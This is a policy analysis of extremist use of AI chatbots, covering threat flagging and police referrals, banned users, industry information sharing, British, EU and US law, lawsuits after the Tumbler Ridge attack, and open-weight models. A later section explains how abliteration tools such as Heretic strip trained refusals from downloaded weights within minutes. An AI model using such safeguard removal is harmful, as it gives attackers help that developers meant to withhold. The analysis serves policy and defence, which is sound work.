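The software wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent users, but innocent users outnumber attackers by so much that almost everyone it flags is innocent. If there were 100 attackers instead of ten, the share of attackers among flagged accounts would rise to about 1 in 1,100, still far too low for the company to send every flag to the police.

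Human review helps a great deal, and a large company can afford it. Reviewing 100,000 accounts at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for nine people. Telling a real plan from a fantasy, a story or a joke is a bigger obstacle than staff time.

In this example, moving from the strict threshold to the looser one finds five more attackers and reports 990 more innocent people, or 198 for each extra attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to those innocent people. Many people would accept 198 short, polite police visits for a chance to stop a mass shooting, but far fewer would if the visits often involved armed officers at the door or led to a permanent record.

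The actual trade-off could be much better or worse than this. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how many accounts a company flags and refers to the police, how many of those referrals the police consider credible, and how many attackers the company missed. O'Leary promises work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", and these would be the most useful figures to publish.

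### Privacy and missed warnings

People tell chatbots about their grievances, illnesses and violent thoughts partly because they expect privacy. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes how hard it is to protect the public without exposing people to surveillance by companies and governments. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some may stop seeking help, and a careful extremist could switch to a local model.

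OpenAI has made a narrower version of this argument. It told the Globe and Mail, as quoted by Edelson, that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced. Across hundreds or thousands of mistaken referrals, that distress is a real harm, especially for somebody who is already unwell, even if it sounds trivial next to eight deaths.

Mistakes would probably also affect some groups more than others. Software that screens for signs of jihadism could flag ordinary Muslims who discuss their faith, along with journalists and researchers. Governments that use broad definitions of terrorism to punish dissent would welcome reports about their citizens' private conversations.

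However, the police may hold information that the company lacks. A vague threat in a chatbot conversation is weak evidence on its own, but it is much stronger if officers know that the person has recently threatened a school or has access to guns. A company that waits until it can prove an imminent plan from its own records prevents the police from making that connection.

This is a good reason to drop the requirement for a stated target and date, as OpenAI has done, but not to report every alarming remark to the police. A company can respond to weaker signs by offering a helpline or asking a specialist to review the account again, and refer cases to the police only when several signs together suggest a threat. Unless the law requires a report, each company sets its own threshold for reporting, so the same conversation could lead to a police visit on one service and only a closed account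 on another.

### Why banned users return

Banning an account may not stop the person behind it. Most chatbots are cheap or free, and a new account requires little proof of identity. A banned user can also borrow someone else's account or use another company's chatbot. Boko Haram's AI units, for instance, switched accounts when one was blocked.

OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users when the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account, but the system missed it. O'Leary's letter says the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. This suggests that the account contained something OpenAI could link to the name, although the letter doesn't explain what that was or why the system had overlooked it.

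Companies can look for banned users who return by comparing details such as phone numbers, payment records and devices. These matches are sometimes wrong, because families share computers and phone numbers pass to new owners. Requiring an identity document would make returning harder, but hundreds of millions of ordinary users would have to hand one over to stop a small number of people, some of whom would use a relative's.

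A ban can still be useful because it interrupts the help a user is getting, and a person who was only curious may give up. But if a company believes someone may kill, closing the account without telling anyone is a poor compromise, because the person can still carry out the plan and the company has given up its best chance of learning more about it.

### Sharing warnings between companies

If a banned user moves to another service, the second company does not know about the first one's concerns unless the first chooses to warn it. Anthropic shared information with other companies after it found the weapons cell in Yemen, but Google told Australia's regulator that it did not share details of accounts banned over terrorist material.

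Social media companies have an older model for this kind of cooperation. Members of GIFCT share hashes of terrorist images and videos so that one company can recognise a file another has found. The method suits propaganda because people repost the same files, but it is much less useful for chatbot conversations, which rarely repeat word for word.

AI companies could instead warn each other about tactics, such as new ways of disguising requests for attack plans. These warnings need not identify anyone, so they carry little risk to privacy, and they could help every company improve its safeguards. Companies could also share identifiers from banned accounts, such as scrambled versions of email addresses or phone numbers, which could stop a dangerous person from moving to another chatbot.

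Sharing a list of people is much riskier than sharing a description of a tactic. If one company wrongly bans a novelist, others may copy the mistake, and the novelist may never learn why every service has banned them. Companies that share identifiers should therefore record the reason for each ban, review the evidence themselves before acting on it, and give users a way to appeal. Sharing only the most serious cases would also limit the damage from mistakes.

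Voluntary sharing depends on companies being willing to take part, and a service like Gab has little reason to join. A company worried about bad publicity may also keep its worst cases to itself. Nor does sharing help a company recognise its own former users, which matters because both of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's known accounts were with OpenAI.

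## What does the law require of hosted AI services?

Hosted AI services have many legal duties, but lawmakers wrote few of them with extremist use in mind. Online safety laws mainly govern companies that publish what their users post, and newer AI laws mainly address disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Neither kind of law necessarily covers a private conversation in which a chatbot translates a leaflet or answers a would-be attacker's questions.

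### Which services the laws cover

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates "hosting services", which store information provided by users at their request. A hosted AI service doesn't necessarily fit this definition. A chatbot company stores user information when it saves uploaded files or past conversations, but the chatbot writes the answers itself, so lawyers can argue either way about whether the DSA covers those answers. The case for coverage is strongest when users can share their conversations or publish chatbot characters for others to use.

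The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation is narrower, because it applies only to hosts that spread users' material to the public. Viggle's public feed, where Lucini found the videos of attackers dancing, would probably be covered, but a private conversation with ChatGPT would not.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which users share material with one another and services that search more than one website or database. A chatbot that does neither and can't generate pornography is not covered, according to *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) from Ofcom, which enforces the Act. Most leading chatbots now search the web, so the Act covers at least that part of what they do. A companion app like the one Jaswant Singh Chail used before he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle could fall outside the Act entirely. If such an app can generate pornography, the Act requires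 age checks, but these wouldn't address the risk from an adult user who tells the app he is an assassin.

The two main American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, instead apply to developers of the most powerful models, which the laws identify mainly by the computing power used in training.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Who is covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
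| EU AI Act | In force, with some rules still being phased in | Assess and reduce systemic risks; mark AI-made output | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models; for marking, most generators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Act on notices of illegal content; report threats to life | Hosts, with extra duties above 45 million monthly EU users | 6% of worldwide turnover |
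| EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation | In force | Remove terrorist content within an hour of an order | Hosts that spread material to the public | 4% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force; ministers can extend it to all AI services | Assess, prevent and remove illegal content | Services for sharing or searching | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
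| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Assessing risks

The Online Safety Act imposes the clearest duty to consider terrorism. A briefing for the British Parliament, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), lists terrorism among the "priority offences" that companies must take proactive measures against. These duties have been in force since March 2025. A service within the Act's scope must assess how likely its users are to encounter terrorist material and how likely they are to use the service to commit an offence.

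The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which come from a model's advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU, and can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, the date given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

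A code of practice explains how developers can comply. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, notes that the code names four systemic risks, and terrorism is not one of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and similar weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation

Heath concludes that terrorism is not a specific risk the EU's AI Office governs. Terrorism is not among the risks the code names, but developers following the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public security. The Commission could therefore press a company about terrorism without changing the law, though it is not obliged to.

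SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Heath finds that none of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk area, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as people who might seek weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI and Anthropic do report some testing for extremism in the documents they publish with new models. That testing is useful, but a company could drop it without breaking SB 53.

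The main federal bill on the subject, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, puts the duty on the government instead. The House of Representatives passed it in November 2025. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist organisations use generative AI, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). (Heath names the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the lead agency, but the committee is the more direct source on the bill.) Heath points out that the bill would not make developers test or change anything. The assessments could still be useful, because much of the current evidence comes from small research groups and the companies themselves.

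### A leaflet, a meme and a single attacker

SB 53 shows how far a law about catastrophes can be from the extremist use that researchers have documented. To count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, a danger has to meet three conditions:

- a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage
- the model would contribute materially to that harm
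- the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user

The law also excludes information from a model that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

| Example | Could it harm enough people? | Does the model do one of the three things? | Catastrophic risk? |
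|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot translates an extremist leaflet | No | No | No |
| An image generator makes a meme celebrating a murderer | No | No | No |
| A chatbot helps one person plan a stabbing | Very unlikely | No | No |
| A chatbot helps one person plan a bombing that could kill 60 people | Yes | No: the explosives are conventional and a human carries out the attack | No |

Lowering the required number of victims wouldn't be enough to cover the bombing in the last example, because the kind of help the model gives would still exclude it at a threshold of five deaths. The bombing plans that GAO's investigators got from two leading chatbots would be excluded for the same reason if the bombs were conventional, even though GAO judged the plans workable.

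Tumbler Ridge would also fall short of the casualty threshold, with 35 deaths and injuries, even if every injury had been serious.

New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so it would probably treat all four examples the same way.

Lawmakers had reasons to draw these laws narrowly. Criminal law already punishes people who bomb crowds or stab classmates, but no comparable law required developers to consider whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. A narrow law is also easier to pass and cheaper to follow. These reasons support a separate law on catastrophes, but they don't make compliance with SB 53 evidence that a chatbot is safe from misuse by terrorists.

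### Preventing and detecting harmful use

None of these laws lists the requests a chatbot must refuse. The Online Safety Act comes closest because it requires services to take proportionate steps to reduce the risk that people use them to commit or help with priority offences. For a chatbot within the Act's scope, refusing to help plan a terrorist attack would be an obvious step. The AI Act requires developers to reduce the systemic risks they find, and SB 53 mostly requires them to follow their own frameworks.

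Britain may soon apply its approach more widely. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in spring 2026, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-made content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The power to deal with how AI services are used matters more for attack planning, because an answer can help a would-be attacker commit an offence even if its text is legal.

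Ministers could use this power to cover any internet service that can generate AI content, including one based abroad with enough links to Britain. They could give Ofcom the same powers over these services as it has over social media companies, including powers to demand information and impose fines. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the rules to cover a much wider range of chatbots, with penalties of up to 10% of global revenue.

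These duties will apply only if ministers draft regulations under the power and Parliament approves them. The *Crime and Policing Act* requires ministers to report their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

Duties to detect extremist use are weaker than duties to prevent it. The DSA bars EU governments from imposing a general duty on companies to monitor what users store. In Britain, Ofcom can order a service to use approved technology to find terrorist content, but only in material that users communicate publicly. The new power lets ministers extend such orders to AI services, but ministers would have to decide whether a chatbot conversation could ever count as public.

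Companies that scan private conversations for signs of an attack therefore do so mostly under their own policies. In many countries, a company could reduce that scanning to save money without breaking any terrorism law.

### Reporting threats to the police

EU law already has a duty that would suit a case like Tumbler Ridge, if it applies to chatbots. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The crime must be likely but need not be imminent, which is a lower threshold than the one OpenAI was using when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account without calling the police. A European company in the same position would have had to work out whether storing conversations made it a host.

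Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 imposes an older duty on everyone. A person who knows or believes they have information that could help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, if they fail to disclose it without a reasonable excuse. An employee who read a chatbot conversation, believed the user was planning a terrorist attack and didn't report it could be committing this offence. The duty wouldn't apply to a planned school shooting without a political, religious, racial or ideological purpose, and staff who never read the conversation would have nothing to disclose.

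The *Crime and Policing Act* could have filled this gap more clearly. It specifically mentions bringing AI services under an existing duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse, but no equivalent duty for terrorism or threats to life. The general power may be broad enough to create one, but a minister who tried would probably face objections that Parliament did not have such a duty in mind.

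US federal law makes a similar distinction. It requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about. A service covered by the federal law on stored communications may also tell the authorities about an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but federal law doesn't require it to.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a loss of control that injures someone. A user telling a chatbot about a planned shooting does not count as one, even if the attack is imminent.

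Canadian privacy law already allowed OpenAI to tell the police about a threat without the user's consent. After Tumbler Ridge, ministers faced pressure to require such reports. An earlier online harms bill, which died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, had been aimed mainly at social media.

Such a duty would be hard to draft, because it has to limit reports about harmless people without requiring imminence, as OpenAI once did. The EU's standard, that a serious crime is likely, is a sensible compromise, especially if the duty applies only after a trained person has reviewed the conversation.

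Companies and regulators would also need to agree on what to report after an attack. Saltman and Gilmour recommend official guidance on how AI providers should assess causality when they report violence connected to a model's output. Without it, one company might report every attacker who had ever used its chatbot while another reported only those who had received useful instructions from it, and their totals would not be comparable.

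### Labelling AI-made material

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer generators of text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time, so their deadline depends on the final form of that change.

A separate rule requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It exempts personal, non-professional use, so it might not cover a teenager who posts dance videos of murderers for fun. The company that made the video app would still have to mark the file.

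A leaflet translated by AI might carry no mark. The AI Act exempts tools that don't substantially change the user's material or its meaning, and a faithful translation arguably preserves the meaning. California's AI Transparency Act requires popular generators to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text.

Labels would help researchers, who struggle to tell which propaganda was made with AI. They would do less to reduce the propaganda's appeal, since much of the slop on TikTok is already obviously fake. Labels also don't show whether material is extremist, so a platform would still have to find the few harmful videos among millions of harmless ones with the same label.

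### Removing content

Once someone posts AI-made propaganda, the ordinary rules about online content apply. Ofcom confirms that the Online Safety Act treats AI-made material shared by users the same as material made by people. A meme that SB 53 does not cover can therefore be illegal content on a British social media site if it encourages terrorism.

The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation lets a national authority order a host to remove terrorist content within one hour. The Digital Services Act adds a slower procedure through which anyone can report illegal content of any kind.

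Regulators also check whether companies respond to ordinary users' reports. In October 2026, X gave Ofcom its first quarterly report on what it does when users report suspected hate and terrorist content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Regular reports could show whether X is responding faster, which the single set of answers that Australia's regulator published could not.

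American law imposes no comparable duty to remove terrorist propaganda. The First Amendment protects most speech that doesn't incite imminent violence, and a separate law shields websites from many claims over what users post. Most removals in the United States therefore depend on the companies' own terms of use.

Removal rules do little to stop extremists from using AI for translation or planning. When someone asks a chatbot about explosives, the harm comes from the user reading the answer, and nobody else may ever see it. Deleting the answer an hour later would also destroy evidence that the police might need.

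### Do British terrorism offences fit generative AI?

Regulators can fine companies, and courts can imprison people under Britain's terrorism laws. In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews those laws for the government, examined how well they fit generative AI. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) distinguishes the person who uses a model from the people "upstream" who develop, train or supply it.

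Existing offences cover users of AI well. Preparing an attack is the same offence whether someone uses AI or a library book. Possessing practical instructions for terrorism, including instructions from a chatbot, can be a crime even without a plan to use them. A person who publishes AI-made material that encourages terrorism or invites support for a banned organisation is as guilty as if they had written it themselves.

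Much extremist propaganda falls outside these offences, whoever made it. Hall stresses that the law covers material that encourages people to commit terrorism, but not material that merely makes them sympathetic to a terrorist's aims. Official logos and pictures of atrocities will often be legal to create. Many of the lion images that Czerwinsky and Macdonald found are presumably legal too.

Hall finds a gap in how terrorism law deals with what he calls chatbot radicalisation. If a lonely man spends months talking to a chatbot that praises Islamic State, terrorism law does not apply to the conversation unless he starts to prepare an attack or collects instructions. Telling a chatbot to support terrorism is not an offence, because a chatbot isn't a person. The chatbot's replies are not an offence either, because no human published them and courts can't try a computer.

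A developer's criminal liability depends almost entirely on intention. Someone who builds a model to help terrorists plan attacks would probably commit several offences. Hall considers releasing a general-purpose model without good safeguards too remote from any attack to be an offence, and he compares companies that do this to knife makers.

Hall also asks whether a developer could be guilty for failing to act after learning that terrorists were using its model. English law sometimes requires people to deal with a danger they have created, a principle developed in a case about a fire started by a dropped cigarette. Hall knows of no case that applies the principle to text-generating software, and thinks it highly doubtful that a court would do so. A careless AI company may therefore face a regulator or a lawsuit, but a terrorism charge is very unlikely.

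To deal with tools built for harm, Hall suggests an offence modelled on Britain's law against hacking tools. It would punish people who make or supply a computer program specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He would base the offence on hatred rather than terrorism because prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce the narrow kinds of material that terrorism law forbids. This would also avoid labelling people as terrorists too readily.

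Hall himself lists three objections to the offence. It might be hard to enforce, because most of the people involved in building AI are overseas. New crimes could frighten developers away from Britain. And little terrorism follows from the great deal of hateful material online, so it is hard to justify punishing people several steps removed from any violence.

The offence would also not cover most of the documented cases. Hall expects propagandists to rely on standard AI tools, and they mostly have. Nobody designed ChatGPT, Viggle or Suno to stir up hatred. Gab's chatbot, which was instructed to doubt the Holocaust, is a more plausible target, but Gab is an American company and prosecutors would still have to prove what the chatbot's creators intended.

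Hall wrote that Chail's was the only case he knew of in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning with a user. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, points out that there are now others. He adds a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers to the better-known cases in the United States and Finland.

These cases don't weaken Hall's legal conclusions much, because existing offences already cover people who plan terrorist attacks with AI. The argument for the new offence he proposes depends more on whether extremists are building chatbots to radicalise people. Allen considers terrorist chatbots "more a spectre than a reality". He found characters on Character.AI that promoted far-right groups, but no evidence that committed extremists had made them.

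### What the British government did next

Home Secretary Mahmood replied for the government in December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). She agreed with Hall that existing laws generally cover people who intend to use AI for terrorism, and accepted that those laws are harder to apply to developers and data engineers. She agreed to include his recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation, which committed the government to considering a new offence but not to creating one.

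Parliament has since introduced a similar offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The offence shows that Parliament will punish people for a tool as well as for what others make with it. But a child abuse model is much easier to define than a terrorist chatbot, because images of child abuse are illegal in themselves, whereas the legality of an extremist text can depend on its purpose and audience.

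On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content, according to *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, by the law firm RPC. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, RPC reported. *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary of the final law by another firm, Wiggin, says that it contains a chatbot offence. But the part of the final Act that deals with AI services and the Online Safety Act contains only the power to make regulations, so Wiggin's summary is weak evidence that the Lords' proposal survived.

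Regulation is probably better suited to general-purpose chatbots than criminal law. A model that answers hundreds of millions of people will sometimes produce something illegal, however careful its developer is. A regulator can assess whether the company took reasonable precautions and order improvements, while a criminal court mainly decides guilt.

### Lawsuits and investigations after attacks

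In North America, the courts may settle some of these questions before legislators do. A wounded girl's family and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of the company over the Florida State University shooting. The suspect had allegedly talked to ChatGPT about attacking a campus (Nickel, 2026, *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*).

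That allegation is more specific than the claim that the Florida attacker used AI, but it doesn't include what ChatGPT replied or whether any reply affected the attack. Official investigators may be able to find out, because an attorney general can usually demand internal records without first proving that the company caused any harm.

In claims of this kind, a victim can argue that a chatbot's replies encouraged or helped the attacker, or that the company knew enough about the danger to warn somebody and didn't. The two arguments face different legal obstacles.

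The best-known obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Section 230 has protected social media companies from many lawsuits over terrorists' posts.

Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information in question. AI companies can argue that a chatbot only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request. Victims can reply that the sentences are new and that the company's own product generated them. Under that rule, the victims seem to have the stronger argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in 2023, when the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the court decided that case without settling the question.

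The failure-to-warn claim raises a different issue because it concerns the company's silence rather than anything it published. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 did not block a claim that a website had failed to warn a user about known attackers. That decision may help British Columbia, which is suing in California.

Even if a claim gets past Section 230, the victim still has to show that the company owed someone a duty. People generally have no legal duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime, but California has made an exception for therapists since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976. A therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Extending this rule to a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users would be a big step for a court. It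 would be a smaller step where, as at Tumbler Ridge, the company's staff had read a particular user's messages and considered calling the police.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) weighs against liability. The court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their services, because the companies had treated its members like any other users. OpenAI could make the same argument about most attackers who have used ChatGPT, but it would be harder to make about a user whose account the company had banned for promoting violence. *Taamneh* also concerned a law against knowingly helping terrorists, whereas a negligence claim doesn't require proof that the company meant to help.

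Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. In a California negligence case, the victim normally has to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. For a claim about advice, the victim would have to show that the attacker used something the chatbot said. OpenAI's defence in the Las Vegas case, that the information was already public, would be strong. For a claim about failure to warn the police, the victim would have to show that the police would probably have acted and that their action would have made a difference.

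Encouragement may be easier to prove than it seems, because a lawyer could compare the chatbot's saved messages with the dates of the attacker's preparations. In Chail's case, that comparison would have helped the company.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can change what a company does. Allen reports that Character.AI removed Disney characters from its service after the Walt Disney Company threatened legal action, while many chatbots based on real extremists remained. Disney had a clear legal right and the money to enforce it. Victims of terrorism rarely have either, which is a reason to make a regulator responsible for enforcement.

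### Free expression and surveillance

People who oppose stronger duties worry first that these duties would restrict lawful speech. Hall gives the example of Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017 after becoming obsessed with a BBC documentary. The BBC had no duty to consider that a viewer might react that way. Hall also argues that AI can help people express themselves, including those with poor literacy or learning difficulties. A company that risks losing 10% of its revenue for helping a terrorist, but nothing for refusing a historian, will refuse many lawful requests.

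Britain's new power partly addresses this, because ministers can use it only to deal with illegal content and priority offences. They can also extend to AI services the existing duties to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression and to handle complaints. Whether these safeguards work will depend on Ofcom, which should publish how often chatbots refuse lawful questions about terrorism as well as how often they answer dangerous ones, so that companies have a reason to avoid both mistakes.

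American courts may give AI companies stronger protection. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept at that stage of the case that the output was speech. Other judges could disagree. A law that dictated what chatbots say about extremism would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one that required companies to report threats.

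Surveillance is the more serious objection to duties to detect and report, because requiring companies to search every conversation would affect all users in order to find very few attackers. One answer is to require companies to report threats they already know about, but not to search for them. The DSA and the US law on child abuse images both take this approach.

This protects privacy but rewards companies that avoid learning how their services are misused. A company with no safety team would have nothing to report, while one that employed hundreds of reviewers could face a penalty for each mistake. A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring large services to have a reasonable system for reviewing the most serious alerts, while letting each service decide how to find those alerts.

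The United States would have particular trouble going further. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If a law meant to catch attackers forced a company to search its users' conversations, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and exclude what it found from a trial, which could make some attackers harder to convict.

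Lauro Fava, of the law firm Pinsent Masons, argues that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would further complicate an Online Safety Act he already considers too prescriptive. Under the new British power, ministers can write different rules for different kinds of AI service and exempt some altogether. But they can also rewrite most of the Act through regulations that Parliament can approve or reject but cannot normally amend.

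## What can duties reach once a model can be downloaded and altered?

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, no law can make its developer refuse or report that person's requests. Duties can still apply to companies that handled the model earlier, such as the developer and the website that distributed it, and to any company that later runs it on a server.

### Why trained refusals can be removed

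A model acquires most of its information from its original training text. The developer then trains it further to refuse harmful requests. This further training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else, and mostly affects whether the model answers rather than what information it contains. Anyone who has the model file can adjust the weights again.

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that models became much more willing to answer without that part. Abliteration builds on this finding.

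People can also trick hosted models into answering, but they can't edit weights that stay on a company's servers. When the company discovers a trick, it can fix it for every user at once. A fix to an open-weight model helps only if people download the new version, and somebody who wants a model without refusals has no reason to download it.

A developer can't fully recall a model once people have downloaded it. It can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but it can't delete files on private computers, and anyone who has a copy can upload it again. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order could end access to a hosted model within hours, but for an open-weight model it would only stop new official downloads, and every existing copy would still work.

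### What reporters found in May 2026

In an investigation that The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times used a free tool called Heretic to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

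Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

In the same month, NPR found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing AI models, compared with about 600 in 2024 (Michigan Public). Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, a count that includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". The site hosts over 2 million models, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, so about 0.3% carry one of these labels.

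The figure of 13 million is Weidmann's own and measures downloads, not people. One enthusiast may try dozens of models, and automated systems download files too. The figure also doesn't show what people did with the models. NPR found users on X who made pornography with them and a cybercrime forum where someone recommended Heretic to a would-be phone scammer, but its only example of extremist use probably involved a hosted service.

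The tests show that models stripped of their safeguards will answer harmful requests. Two such models complied with 89% and 100% of requests in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. The tests are weaker evidence of uplift, because the Financial Times doesn't report that experts checked the answers or compared them with web search results. Alice also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells safety testing.

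Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, worries more about the tone of these models' replies. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. The Windsor Castle case makes this concern plausible, although the chatbot in that case, Replika, was a hosted app and its replies were sometimes discouraging.

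### Hardware, skill and the gap in ability

Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can run a model without guardrails. That is true of small models, but the best open-weight models are far too large for such a laptop. A compressed model needs roughly half a byte of memory for each weight, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has available, while one with a trillion needs about 500 gigabytes. An extremist who wants to run one of the largest models therefore has to buy expensive equipment or rent a server.

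Removing a model's safeguards takes much less skill than it did when 4chan users were customising LLaMA in 2023, and downloading a version without them takes hardly any. But a model can't supply the nerve, materials and practical ability that an attack requires. Users also have to recognise when the model is wrong, which is harder for beginners, and the small models they can run at home are more likely to make mistakes.

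The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, according to the latest estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

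Estimates based on other measures are longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) put it at six to seven months for cyberattacks and related skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

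| What the estimate measures | Gap | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, leading open model | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 29 May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | About 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Cyber skills | 6–7 months | 16 October 2026 | Lee and Barry |

These figures compare the best models of each kind. Someone using a laptop is further behind, because the leading open models won't run on one. The gap also changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew while no better open model appeared. AI companies may also have had stronger private models earlier than the public dates suggest.

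For most documented extremist use, it makes little difference that open models lag hosted ones by a few months. Open models could translate a leaflet or write an antisemitic joke well before 2026. The lag matters more for demanding work, such as the missile software that the cell in northern Yemen wrote with Claude Code. If a hosted service refuses to help with such work today, an open model stripped of its safeguards might provide that help within a year, at least to a group that can afford the servers.

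### What a developer could do before release

A developer can best reduce harm before it publishes the weights. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category at this stage. For an open-weight model, the most informative test uses a copy whose refusals the developer has removed. Outsiders are likely to remove them soon after release, and testing only the original model reveals little about what people will be able to do with the altered one.

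Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release a model it judges a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. A model that could help someone plan a stabbing or an ordinary bombing would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

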